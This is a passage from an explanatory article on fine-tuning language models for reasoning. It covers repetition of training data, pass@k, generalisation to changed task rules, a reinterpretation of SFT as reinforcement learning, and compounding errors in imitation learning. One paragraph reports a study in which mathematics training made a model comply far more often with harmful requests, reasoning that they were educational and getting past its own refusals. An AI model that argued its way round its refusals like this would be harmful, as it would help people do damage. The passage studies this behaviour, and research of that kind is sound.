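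Kopiczko and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning brought out abilities the models already had. Another of their experiments supports this: Olmo3-7B did about as well when trained only on demonstrations with wrong final answers as when trained on correct ones. After 16 epochs, it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 with the wrong demonstrations and 37.3% with the correct ones. The model evidently did not need correct arguments to learn how to write a long one and finish it. Kopiczko and colleagues point out that the result may also be due to the wrong demonstrations coming from harder problems.

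### What a single answer does not reveal

All these accuracies describe a typical response. Many applications instead let a model try a problem several times and use a checker, such as a test suite for code, to pick a correct attempt. Pass@$k$ is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a model can become less likely to solve a problem in many guesses while its accuracy with one guess rises. They trained a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K for up to 100 epochs. Its accuracy with one guess improved almost throughout, although held-out loss soon began to rise. The share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped, which they attributed to overconfidence. When they needed varied solutions to train a checking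 model, they trained the model that generated those solutions for only two epochs.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3-8B to answer MATH problems without written reasoning. Over four epochs, pass@1 rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, while pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%.

If a model answers a single problem correctly with probability $c$, it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-c)^k$, which always increases with $c$. Over several problems, however, average pass@$k$ can fall while average accuracy on one attempt rises. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that is certain of the right answer to one problem and certain of a wrong answer to another. It scores 50% however many attempts it makes. A second model gives the right answer to each problem with a probability of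 0.1. It scores 10% on one attempt but 52% on seven, and it approaches 100% with more. Easy examples seem to cause much of the harm, since further training on the easiest problems was already lowering pass@$k$ by the end of the first epoch.

In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, repetition raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. On AIME 2024, Olmo3-7B's pass@16 rose from 46.7% after one epoch to 80.0% after sixteen. A likely reason is that the model trained for one epoch failed to finish its answers so often that extra attempts only partly made up for it.

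Ruan and colleagues looked for other hidden harms by comparing two stages of one training run. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples with LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The model solved 75.6% of the GSM8K test problems after three epochs and 76.4% after ten, but its perplexity on the test solutions was about four and a half times as high after ten. Ruan and colleagues call this state over-memorisation, and they also found it with full fine-tuning and in other model families.

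The later model was slightly less robust than the earlier one. Its average accuracy on six less familiar test sets was 2.1 points lower, though about half of this drop came from a single set, and it did better on another. It also scored 1.7 points lower when the prompt ended with a harmless opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together". These differences are small enough that another training run might change them.

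The changes in variety and confidence were larger. The later model's wording was less varied, with a diversity score of 37.7 against the earlier model's 47.7, and its pass@$k$ was lower for three or more attempts. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.145 to 0.204, mostly because it was over 90% confident in most of its responses. It also became easier to tell from the model's loss whether an example had been in its training set, which matters if the examples are private. A test for this scored 58.5 on the earlier model and 72.2 on the later one, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

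### Damage that appears in later training

RL can only reinforce what a model sometimes writes, so it has fewer kinds of response to reinforce if SFT has made the model's responses less varied. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found that eight epochs of SFT gave better results than two before RL, but visibly worse results after it. *EvoLM* (2025), which studied a one-billion-parameter model, also reports smaller gains from RL after excessive SFT. Some repetition still helped in *Quagmires*, where two passes over half of the examples beat one pass over all of them in most experiments, both before and after RL.

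Repetition can also leave a model fragile to later training that is unrelated to reasoning. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained adapters for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The model could already solve 94.7% of the test problems, so it had almost nothing to learn from this training, and any later difference must come from how Sheikh presented the solutions.

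The "drilled" model was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. The "once-trained" model was trained on 4,480 solutions once each, in the same number of updates. The "fresh-solution" model was trained on the same 579 problems as often as the drilled model, but with a different correct solution each time. Sheikh then trained each model on everyday instructions, either for one epoch at the original learning rate or for 20 updates at three times that rate. In a third test, Sheikh rewarded each model for bare answers to short puzzles, also for 20 updates at the higher rate. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved when it had to write out its reasoning.

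| Model | Before later training | One epoch of instructions | Instructions, higher rate | Bare answers, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Comparison with the fresh-solution model, which had just as few problems, shows that repeated texts caused the damage. The number of passes also mattered, since a copy of the drilled model saved after about three passes showed little damage. The repetition did harm without leading to memorisation in the strict sense. Even the fully drilled model was far from that point, predicting 90.7% of the tokens in its examples correctly, compared with 85.1% for the untrained model.

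Most of the lost ability was easy to restore. After the harsher instruction training, five updates on new mathematics solutions (160 examples in all) closed 98% of the gap between the drilled and once-trained models. Twenty updates on reasoning with almost no mathematics worked equally well, so the later training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. In a gentler test, mixing the original solutions into the later training as 6.25% of each batch prevented almost all of the damage.

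The drop recurred in other runs and models, but in the harsher instruction test its size ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. All the experiments used adapters, so full fine-tuning might behave differently.

Seeing more examples was clearly better than repetition when Sheikh trained the same model on a procedure it didn't yet have. The task was to multiply five-digit numbers in base seven within 2,048 tokens, which the model could almost never do before training. Afterwards, the drilled model solved 37.9% of new problems and the once-trained model 66.3%, with the fresh-solution model in between. Kopiczko and colleagues' models may have gained from repetition because they were already capable of the reasoning and mainly had to learn to use and finish it.

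### Choosing a measure

A developer who saves a copy of the model after each epoch has to choose which one to use. In one of Ruan and colleagues' runs, the copy with the lowest held-out perplexity came from epoch 2 and scored 51.7% on familiar tests and 70.6% on unfamiliar ones, while the copy with the highest held-out accuracy came from epoch 9 and scored 53.0% and 67.9%. Ruan and colleagues recommend choosing the most accurate copy whose perplexity is within a set limit. They also averaged the parameters of copies from epochs 3 and 10, and the resulting model was more accurate than either copy on GSM8K and on the unfamiliar tests.

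If RL comes next, single-answer accuracy before RL is a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. In one set of runs by Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, it explained only 43% of the variation. Held-out loss and pass@$k$ for a large $k$ were much better predictors. Held-out loss is therefore still useful as a warning that the model has lost alternative answers, although OpenAI's researchers were right to disregard it when they wanted better single responses.

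Neither kind of measurement is certain to reveal the fragility that Sheikh found. Accuracy before the later training showed no sign of it. Sheikh also measured how much less probable the untrained model's own solutions had become after fine-tuning. For the drilled model, each token was about 10% less likely on average, and the measure was also unusually high for the other models drilled on mathematics. But a model that Sheikh had moved three quarters as far on this measure without repetition was unharmed in the harsher tests, while an arithmetic model with a much lower value lost 27.1 points. Sheikh therefore advises putting the model through its next stage of training and testing it again, both when it must write out its reasoning and when it can answer directly.

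## Do models trained on demonstrations fail when the task changes?

Most of the tests so far used new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the widely quoted claim that RL prepares a model for task shift, such as a change in the rules, and SFT does not. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, they trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a navigation task, then changed one rule in each.

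In the card game, the model gets four cards and has to write an expression that equals 24, using each card's number exactly once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. If the cards are a jack, 7, 6 and 1, then 10 + 7 + 6 + 1 = 24 is a solution under the training rule. Under the new rule the same sum comes to 25, so the model has to find another expression, such as (11 − 7) × 6 × 1.

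In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real city streets and chooses a move at each step. It trained to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", but the test required relative ones such as "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and one with images. The table gives success rates under the new rules. For navigation, this is the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

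| Task under the new rule | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Chu and colleagues found the same contrast when they changed the pictures instead of the rules, for example by training on black suits and testing on red ones.

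The navigation result is the most striking because SFT removed an ability the model already had. Before this training, it chose the right relative direction in four steps out of five. RL's advantage in the card game is less impressive, because the RL-trained model still failed 85% of the time under the new rule.

RL started from a model that had already been through some SFT, which Chu and colleagues considered necessary to make its output format stable enough for RL. The experiment therefore compares more SFT with a switch to RL. During RL, a checking program commented on each answer and the model could try again. RL generalised better when the model had more attempts, so practice in using such comments may account for part of the gain.

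The word "memorizes" is also questionable. Chu and colleagues use it to mean near-exact copying, but testing a model on new rules does not measure copying. A model that had memorised no hands of cards could fail the test in the same way.

### Instructions that never change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that the models could still solve the problems but no longer used the rules in the prompt. If every training prompt has the same sentence about jacks, queens and kings, using that sentence doesn't lower the loss, so the model can learn to go straight from the cards to an expression.

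They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box back, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The Sokoban training set had 3,981 moves from solved puzzles, all on a six-by-six grid with one box, and the moves were always called up, down, left and right. The test prompts renamed the moves, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. Success under new instructions rose briefly during training and then fell to nearly zero in every case but one (Qwen2.5-7B on the card game).

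To find out what had gone wrong, Lin and colleagues first counted how often a model's response was in a form that the new instructions allowed. This share started high and dropped quickly during training. They then built "fake" versions of the tasks, in which the prompt stated the new rule but the scoring program still applied the old one. Success on these was close to the level on ordinary training-style problems, both in Sokoban and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the card game, whereas a model that was merely confused by the new wording would have failed. A model still following the old rule would, for example, write 10 + 7 + 6 + 1 even when the prompt set the jack's value at 11.

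Lin and colleagues remedied this by varying the instructions during training. For each Sokoban example, they replaced the four move names with random words and stated their meanings in the prompt. In the card game, they used several values for the face cards, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. The models then succeeded considerably more often on instructions they had never seen, while their accuracy on the original task hardly changed. Their success on the fake versions collapsed, which is good evidence that they now relied on the stated rule.

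The same explanation may apply to the logic puzzles on which accuracy fell to nearly zero when knights became liars. Knights told the truth in every training puzzle, so the models could learn to solve the puzzles without checking whether knights lied.

A rule change can also make a problem harder. Chu and colleagues' new card rule did this by introducing the numbers 11 to 13, which never appeared in training. Lin and colleagues tested harder problems separately, using larger Sokoban grids, two boxes, five cards or numbers from 14 to 19. Models trained only on answers did much worse on these problems. Demonstrations with a chain of thought helped a lot, and when they were combined with varied prompts, SFT matched or outperformed RL.

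However, RL contributed to this success, because the chains of thought used for SFT came from copies of Qwen3-8B that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on each task. They sampled 16 responses to each problem from these copies and kept the correct ones.

Varied prompts also do not explain why RL did better than SFT when neither used them. Chu and colleagues used a single rule for both kinds of training, and only SFT destroyed the model's ability to follow a different one.

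### SFT as a kind of RL

In *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), Wu and colleagues trace SFT's weakness to a reward hidden in its loss. RL changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \big],$$

which makes responses more likely in proportion to their reward. SFT follows the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ for one demonstration $y^*$. Multiplying and dividing by the probability of the response turns this into an average over the model's own responses:

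$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

The fraction takes the place of the reward, so SFT is equivalent to RL with a reward of $1/p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for any other response, including other correct ones. The reward is larger for demonstrations the model is less likely to write. If the model gives a demonstration a probability of one in a thousand, the reward for reproducing it is 1,000.

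The correction cancels the fraction's denominator. In practice, this means multiplying the loss for each token by the probability $p_t$ that the model gives to the demonstrated token:

$$L_{\text{corrected}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{sg}[p_t]\, \log p_t.$$

Here $\text{sg}$ means that the training program treats the value as a constant when it computes the gradient. Since $p_t \nabla \log p_t = \nabla p_t$, training with the corrected loss maximises the probability itself instead of its logarithm. Ordinary SFT pushes up the score of the demonstrated token in proportion to $1 - p_t$, while the corrected loss does so in proportion to $p_t(1 - p_t)$.

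| Probability of the demonstrated token | Ordinary SFT | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The difference is greatest for tokens to which the model gives very low probability. If a worked multiplication has "Total" where the model would almost always write "Sum", ordinary SFT changes the model a lot even though only the wording differs, while the corrected loss changes it very little. But the corrected loss also changes the model very little when the unlikely token is the right digit and the model has not yet learnt to carry. The correction therefore seems best suited to tasks that the model can mostly do already, and poorly suited to teaching it something new. The correction also leaves the prefixes unchanged.

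According to Lin and colleagues, the corrected loss improves generalisation. But the derivation alone cannot explain why SFT fails, because the equation also holds for SFT runs that generalise. The quality of the demonstrations may matter too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues trained on data of uneven quality. A loss that gives little weight to surprising tokens could help on such data by limiting the damage from bad examples.

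### Longer training and better demonstrations

Ren and colleagues kept the ordinary loss but varied the training and the data. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long chains of thought, written by the larger Qwen3-32B and all ending in correct answers. After one epoch, they found the usual pattern. Accuracy in mathematics had risen sharply, but gains elsewhere were small, and the model had become worse at following instructions.

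They then trained for eight epochs, or 640 updates. The table gives averages over three runs on 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), programming problems (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and following explicit instructions about the form of a response (IFEval). The last column is the average length of a GPQA response in tokens.

| Updates | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Length on GPQA |
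|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

After 20 updates the model was worse on all four tests, and after 640 it was better on all of them. A researcher who stopped early would conclude that SFT on mathematics harms other abilities. Ren and colleagues found a similar dip and recovery with demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1, with programming problems as training data, and with several other models.

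The response lengths suggest that, during the dip, the model had learnt to write long, exploratory responses but not to finish them. Responses averaged 23,300 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many probably never reached an answer. Later responses were shorter and more accurate, so at least part of the recovery came from finishing more of them, as in the experiments on repeated data. Repeating a small dataset was also clearly better here, scoring 61.7% on AIME 2024 against 48.0% for a single pass over more examples in the same 640 updates.

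More training did not always help. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 epochs, accuracy eventually dropped on most tests, including mathematics.

The content of the demonstrations made an even larger difference. Ren and colleagues removed the chains of thought from their dataset and kept only the final worked solutions. They also tried mixed-quality human solutions to the same problems, and chains of thought for Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target.

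| Demonstrations for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with chains of thought | 66.0 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Same, final solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with chains of thought | 41.7 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

Countdown is much like Chu and colleagues' card game, yet SFT on Countdown nearly tripled a model's accuracy on competition mathematics. Countdown contains no advanced mathematics, so the model must have gained from demonstrations of trying an approach, checking it and backtracking. But SFT probably taught the model to use mathematical knowledge it already had. After the same training, the AIME accuracy of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

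Small models copied the form of the reasoning without much of its benefit. After eight epochs on the mathematics data, Qwen3-1.7B's average response on GPQA had grown from 3,800 to 28,200 tokens, and its accuracy had dropped from 14.3% to 9.4%. On one number problem, it found the right candidates early, then kept repeating that it should check 17, 53 and 71 until it ran out of tokens. But it improved on some tests. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%.

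Ren and colleagues also compared how well the 1.7B and 14B models predicted the training demonstrations. Some of the 14B model's largest advantages were in predicting words such as "alternatively", "wait" and "check", which mark a change of direction. The 1.7B model had apparently learnt many of the calculations but not when to reconsider them. The comparison used only 11 demonstrations, though they contained about 122,000 tokens.

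Training on mathematics also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 such requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge the responses. Before training, Qwen3-14B-Base complied fully with 20.0% of them. Training on mathematics with chains of thought raised this to 53.7%, while training on the same solutions without chains of thought raised it only to 23.3%. The model trained with chains of thought often began with a warning, then reasoned that the request had an educational purpose, and went on to answer. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learnt to keep looking for ways round obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse. If so, the increase in harmful compliance is also a kind of generalisation, which tests of reasoning would not detect.

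### Giving SFT as much data as RL

None of this compares SFT and RL on equal data. In a typical comparison, RL draws several responses to each question while SFT gets one demonstration. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, therefore increased the SFT data to match RL, which used eight responses per question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve benchmarks from other areas, such as science, planning and Chinese-language exams.

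The SFT demonstrations came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that Hou and colleagues had trained with RL. The small datasets had one correct response per question, about 15,000 in all. The large ones had about 138,000 responses, as many as RL had used, and roughly 98,600 ended in a wrong answer. The best mixture in the table took 70% of its responses from the RL-trained model for the small dataset and 90% for the large one, with the rest from Qwen3-14B. The middle column leaves out MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+.

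| Training | Small dataset, 12 tests | Small dataset, 10 tests | Large dataset, 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 | 33.8 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.8 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's responses | 38.7 | 43.2 | 43.7 |
| SFT, best mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 | 44.4 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's responses | 34.9 | 41.7 | 36.7 |

With the large dataset, SFT on the RL-trained model's responses did as well as RL, and the 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 points higher. That difference is too small to show that SFT was better, because each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of test questions, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training runs. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was 50/50 and scored 42.6, about the same as RL's 42.5.

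The ten-test column shows that much of the original gap may have little to do with reasoning. A model that knew none of the answers would score about 10% on MMLU-Pro by guessing among ten options, but the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's responses scored 1.1%, and those trained on the three mixtures with the most Qwen3-14B data scored between 0.7% and 3.8%. Most likely, these models either wrote their answers in a format that the scoring program did not recognise or failed to finish. Even the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored only 9.2% in Hou and colleagues' test, whereas Ren and colleagues measured 34.8% for the same model with a prompt that specified the answer format.

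Without the two MMLU-Pro tests, the gap between RL and SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0. The small 70/30 mixture, which uses no extra data, comes within 0.3 points of RL. The large datasets may therefore have helped partly because the models learnt, or kept, an answer format that the scoring program accepted. But a model that loses points for using the wrong format is still less useful, and RL on the same mathematics questions did not cause this problem. It resembles the failure in Sokoban, where SFT models solved the puzzle but named the moves wrongly.

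The gain from more data may also have arisen because the small runs stopped too soon. Hou and colleagues trained for one epoch with a low learning rate, conditions under which Ren and colleagues saw especially poor transfer. To check this, Hou and colleagues repeated smaller datasets until the amount of training was about the same, but the full dataset still did better. Ren and colleagues found the opposite when they compared repetition with new examples. However, Hou and colleagues' additional examples were mostly further responses to the same questions, so the two experiments did not vary the same thing.

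Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit to rare solution methods. They used a language model to label the methods in each response and found 138, most of them uncommon. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used these methods more often in other subjects. When they left out responses with rare methods, the number of correct MMLU-Pro responses that used such a method dropped from 108 to 40. But this count excludes correct responses that used other methods, so a model might have answered the same questions correctly in another way.

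They also prove a version of this idea for a very simple transformer with one attention layer. Each training question has $K$ correct answers, which stand for different methods, and the demonstrations nearly always show the same one. At test time only one method works. A model trained with SFT generalises to methods that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations, but is right at most half the time if the test needs methods that make up less than $1/K$ of them. RL rewards every correct answer equally, and the model learns them all. The proof assumes the starting model is equally likely to use each method. A real model is usually more likely to use some methods and may rarely try the others.

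### Differences that remain

The source of the responses mattered even when their number was the same. SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses scored 36.7 against 43.8 for RL, and 39.7 against 42.5 on the second model. Hou and colleagues closed the gap only by including responses from a model already trained with RL. Their experiment shows that SFT can pass on the gains from RL, which is useful for training another model, but it does not show that the developer could have skipped RL.

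A good enough teacher can outweigh this. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on the same mathematics questions and for the same number of updates as their main SFT run. The RL model reached at most 19.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 66.0% for SFT on Qwen3-32B's solutions, and it also scored lower in programming and science. They warn against reading this as a general result, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and RL depends heavily on how the developer designs the reward. SFT also used solutions from a much larger model, while RL was limited to those the 14B model could find by itself.

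RL also seems to depend less than SFT on varied training data. Models trained with RL could still follow a new rule when every training prompt stated the old one, whereas SFT models needed varied prompts to do so. One plausible reason is that RL reinforces responses the model already gives, so it changes less of the model's other behaviour. Lin and colleagues cite two studies in which RL left models closer to their starting point than SFT did. They also found that keeping an SFT model close to its starting point made it better at following new instructions, although varied prompts helped more.

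Part of RL's advantage may be unrelated to the change of task, because RL gives a model practice at continuing its own text, which could help with any long problem, familiar or not. When Qwen3-1.7B keeps returning to 17, 53 and 71, the problem may have been too hard from the start, or the model's own earlier output may have caused it to get stuck.

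## How can one mistake lead to many?

A driver who always stays in lane never shows how to get back into it. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem around 1990 with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van. According to Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes. Pomerleau then switched to behaviour cloning. A person drove the van for about five minutes while the network learned to predict the person's steering direction from 30-by-32-pixel camera images.

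In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes how he created the missing examples. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to produce 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side or up to 6 degrees off course. A simple geometric rule then gave the steering direction that would return the van to the point the driver had been heading for. With these added examples, the network could drive on several kinds of road at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

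ALVINN also had trouble when test conditions differed from those in training. A network that had trained on a dirt road with a ditch on the right swerved from side to side when Pomerleau tested it in the opposite direction, with the ditch on the left.

Pomerleau's solution is hard to copy for text. Geometry determines how to steer from a shifted position, but no similar rule gives the right continuation of an essay or a proof with a mistake in it. Mistakes also last longer in text. ALVINN saw only the current image, so once the van was back in the middle of the road, its input was the same as if it had never strayed. A language model's mistake stays in the prefix even after the model has corrected it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) notes that policies which take their own previous actions as input often do far worse in use than on held-out demonstrations.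 For a language model that uses no tools, everything in the prefix after the prompt is its own previous actions.

### Three things called compounding

Researchers use the word "compounding" for several different problems. In the simplest, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing $H$ steps is then $p^H$. Setting this equal to a desired success rate $s$ gives the length of task that the model completes with that probability:

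$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising the accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point but lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that progress can appear to slow on tests of short tasks while the length of tasks that models complete is still growing fast.

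In this case one mistake doesn't lead to others. A model with an accuracy of 0.999 per step makes an average of one slip per 1,000 steps, both early and late in a task. The chance of success falls with length only because a single slip fails the task. A person with the same slip rate would do just as badly, so the problem isn't specific to training on demonstrations.

A slip can also make later steps wrong even though the model carries them out correctly. After writing "1234 × 8 = 9842", a model that makes no further errors still gets a total that is 30 too low. For a purer example, suppose a model has to write 0 1 0 1 0 1 and has learnt to write whichever digit differs from the previous one. If it slips at the third digit, it writes 0 1 1 0 1 0. Every digit from the third onwards is wrong, and this continues until a second slip happens to put the sequence right again. With a probability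 $e$ of slipping at each step, the expected number of wrong digits is

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{H+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives this formula for an earlier sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen. If $e$ is 0.001, the formula gives 4.7 wrong digits in 100 and 284 in 1,000. A sequence ten times as long has about 60 times as many wrong digits, even though the model is no more likely to make a mistake after an earlier one than before it. A steep rise in wrong steps is therefore not evidence that earlier mistakes have made the model more error-prone.

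The third problem is that own-error shift can make further slips more likely after the first. Suppose the first slip raises the chance of a slip at each step from 0.001 to 0.01 for the rest of the task. The expected number of slips rises from 0.10 to 0.14 in a 100-step task, but from 1 to 4.3 in a 1,000-step task, because the model spends more of the longer task at the higher rate.

To tell these problems apart, an experimenter has to count new mistakes separately from the consequences of old ones. Sinha and colleagues do this by checking whether each step follows correctly from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. By that standard, the model that wrote 0 1 1 0 1 0 made one mistake. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models make new mistakes more often after an earlier one.

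### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much a small error rate can increase total cost in the worst case. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over $H$ steps. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in a given state, and that the model would choose a different action in a fraction $e$ of the states the expert visits. For simplicity, let this fraction be the same at every step.

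1. Until the model first disagrees with the expert, it has visited only states that the expert would have visited. The chance that the first disagreement comes at any particular step is therefore at most $e$.
2. Adding up these chances, the probability that the model has left the expert's path by step $t$ is at most $te$.
3. If it has not left, step $t$ costs the same as it would for the expert. If it has left, the error rate $e$ gives no information about its behaviour, so the extra cost could be as high as 1. On average, then, the extra cost of step $t$ is at most $te$.
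4. Adding up the extra cost of all the steps gives

$$J_{\text{model}} - J_{\text{expert}} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} te \;=\; e\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2} \;\le\; eH^2.$$

The square appears because a longer task gives the model more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to ruin. If only the final answer counts, so that the whole response is scored 0 or 1, an early mistake does no more harm than a late one. The model's failure rate then exceeds the expert's by at most $eH$.

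Errors need not be independent for the argument to hold, because the sum in the second step is an upper limit even if they tend to occur together. The limit $eH^2$ also holds if some steps are more error-prone than others, as long as $e$ is the average error rate.

The assumption that the expert always acts the same way does not suit text, where a good writer might put either "Total" or "Sum". Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, show that a bound of order $eH^2$ still holds if $e$ measures the total variation distance between the model's and the expert's probabilities for the next action. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same set of actions.

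Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the cost really is this high. As Ross and colleagues restate it, the model's total cost is

$$J_{\text{model}} = (1-eH)\,J_{\text{expert}} + eH^2.$$

A model would give this result if it went wrong at the first step with probability $eH$, incurred the full cost at every step from then on, and otherwise did as well as the expert. For example, if $e$ is 0.001 and $H$ is 100, it fails at the first step in 10% of runs. Averaged over all 100 steps, that is an error rate of one in 1,000, but the expected extra cost is 10 if the expert's own cost is zero.

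The models that failed the path-star task made errors of this kind. Suppose a graph has two arms and the model must write 40 nodes after the start. A model that guesses the first node and copies the rest will guess wrong half the time. Under teacher forcing, a wrong guess makes only one of the 40 nodes wrong, so the average error rate is 1.25%. When the model writes the path on its own, a wrong guess makes all 40 nodes wrong, so it gets 20 nodes wrong on average. The bound is also 20, since $0.0125 \times 40^2 = 20$.

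Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would match the expert perfectly on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single demonstration, so the example doesn't show that cloning would produce such a poor policy. They construct harder problems on which quadratic growth is unavoidable, though later theorists find slower growth under different assumptions.

### How much a chance of repair helps

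The quadratic bound assumes that the model never finds its way back. To see how much depends on this, suppose a model on the right track slips with probability $e = 0.001$ at each step. After a slip, every step counts as wrong until the model repairs the mistake, which it does with probability $r$ per step. If $w_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is wrong, then

$$w_t = (1-r)\,w_{t-1} + e\,(1-w_{t-1}), \qquad w_0 = 0.$$

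Adding up $w_t$ over the whole task gives the expected number of wrong steps:

| Chance of repair per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 368 | 9,001 |
| 1% | 3.6 | 83 | 901 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 9.8 | 99 |
| Immediate repair | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Without repair, the number of wrong steps at first grows roughly as $eH^2/2$, which would give 5 in 100 steps and 500 in 1,000. Growth then slows because the number of wrong steps can't exceed the length of the task. With repair, each slip leads to about $1/r$ wrong steps on average, and the total eventually grows in proportion to the task's length. Even a 10% chance of repair per step reduces the number of wrong steps in 1,000 from 368 to fewer than 10.

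Ross and colleagues prove a more general result. If a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the model's extra cost is at most $ueH$. The value of $u$ is small when the expert could recover within a few steps, as on an empty road. It can be as large as $H$ when the mistake is irreversible, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner.

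However, $e$ in this result is the error rate on the states that the model visits. Ordinary behaviour cloning measures and reduces the error rate on the expert's states, and that rate may be much lower. The fact that an expert could recover from a mistake therefore helps only if the model has learned what the expert would do there. In DAgger, the remedy Ross and colleagues propose, the expert provides the right action for the states that the model reaches.

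### Must language models diverge?

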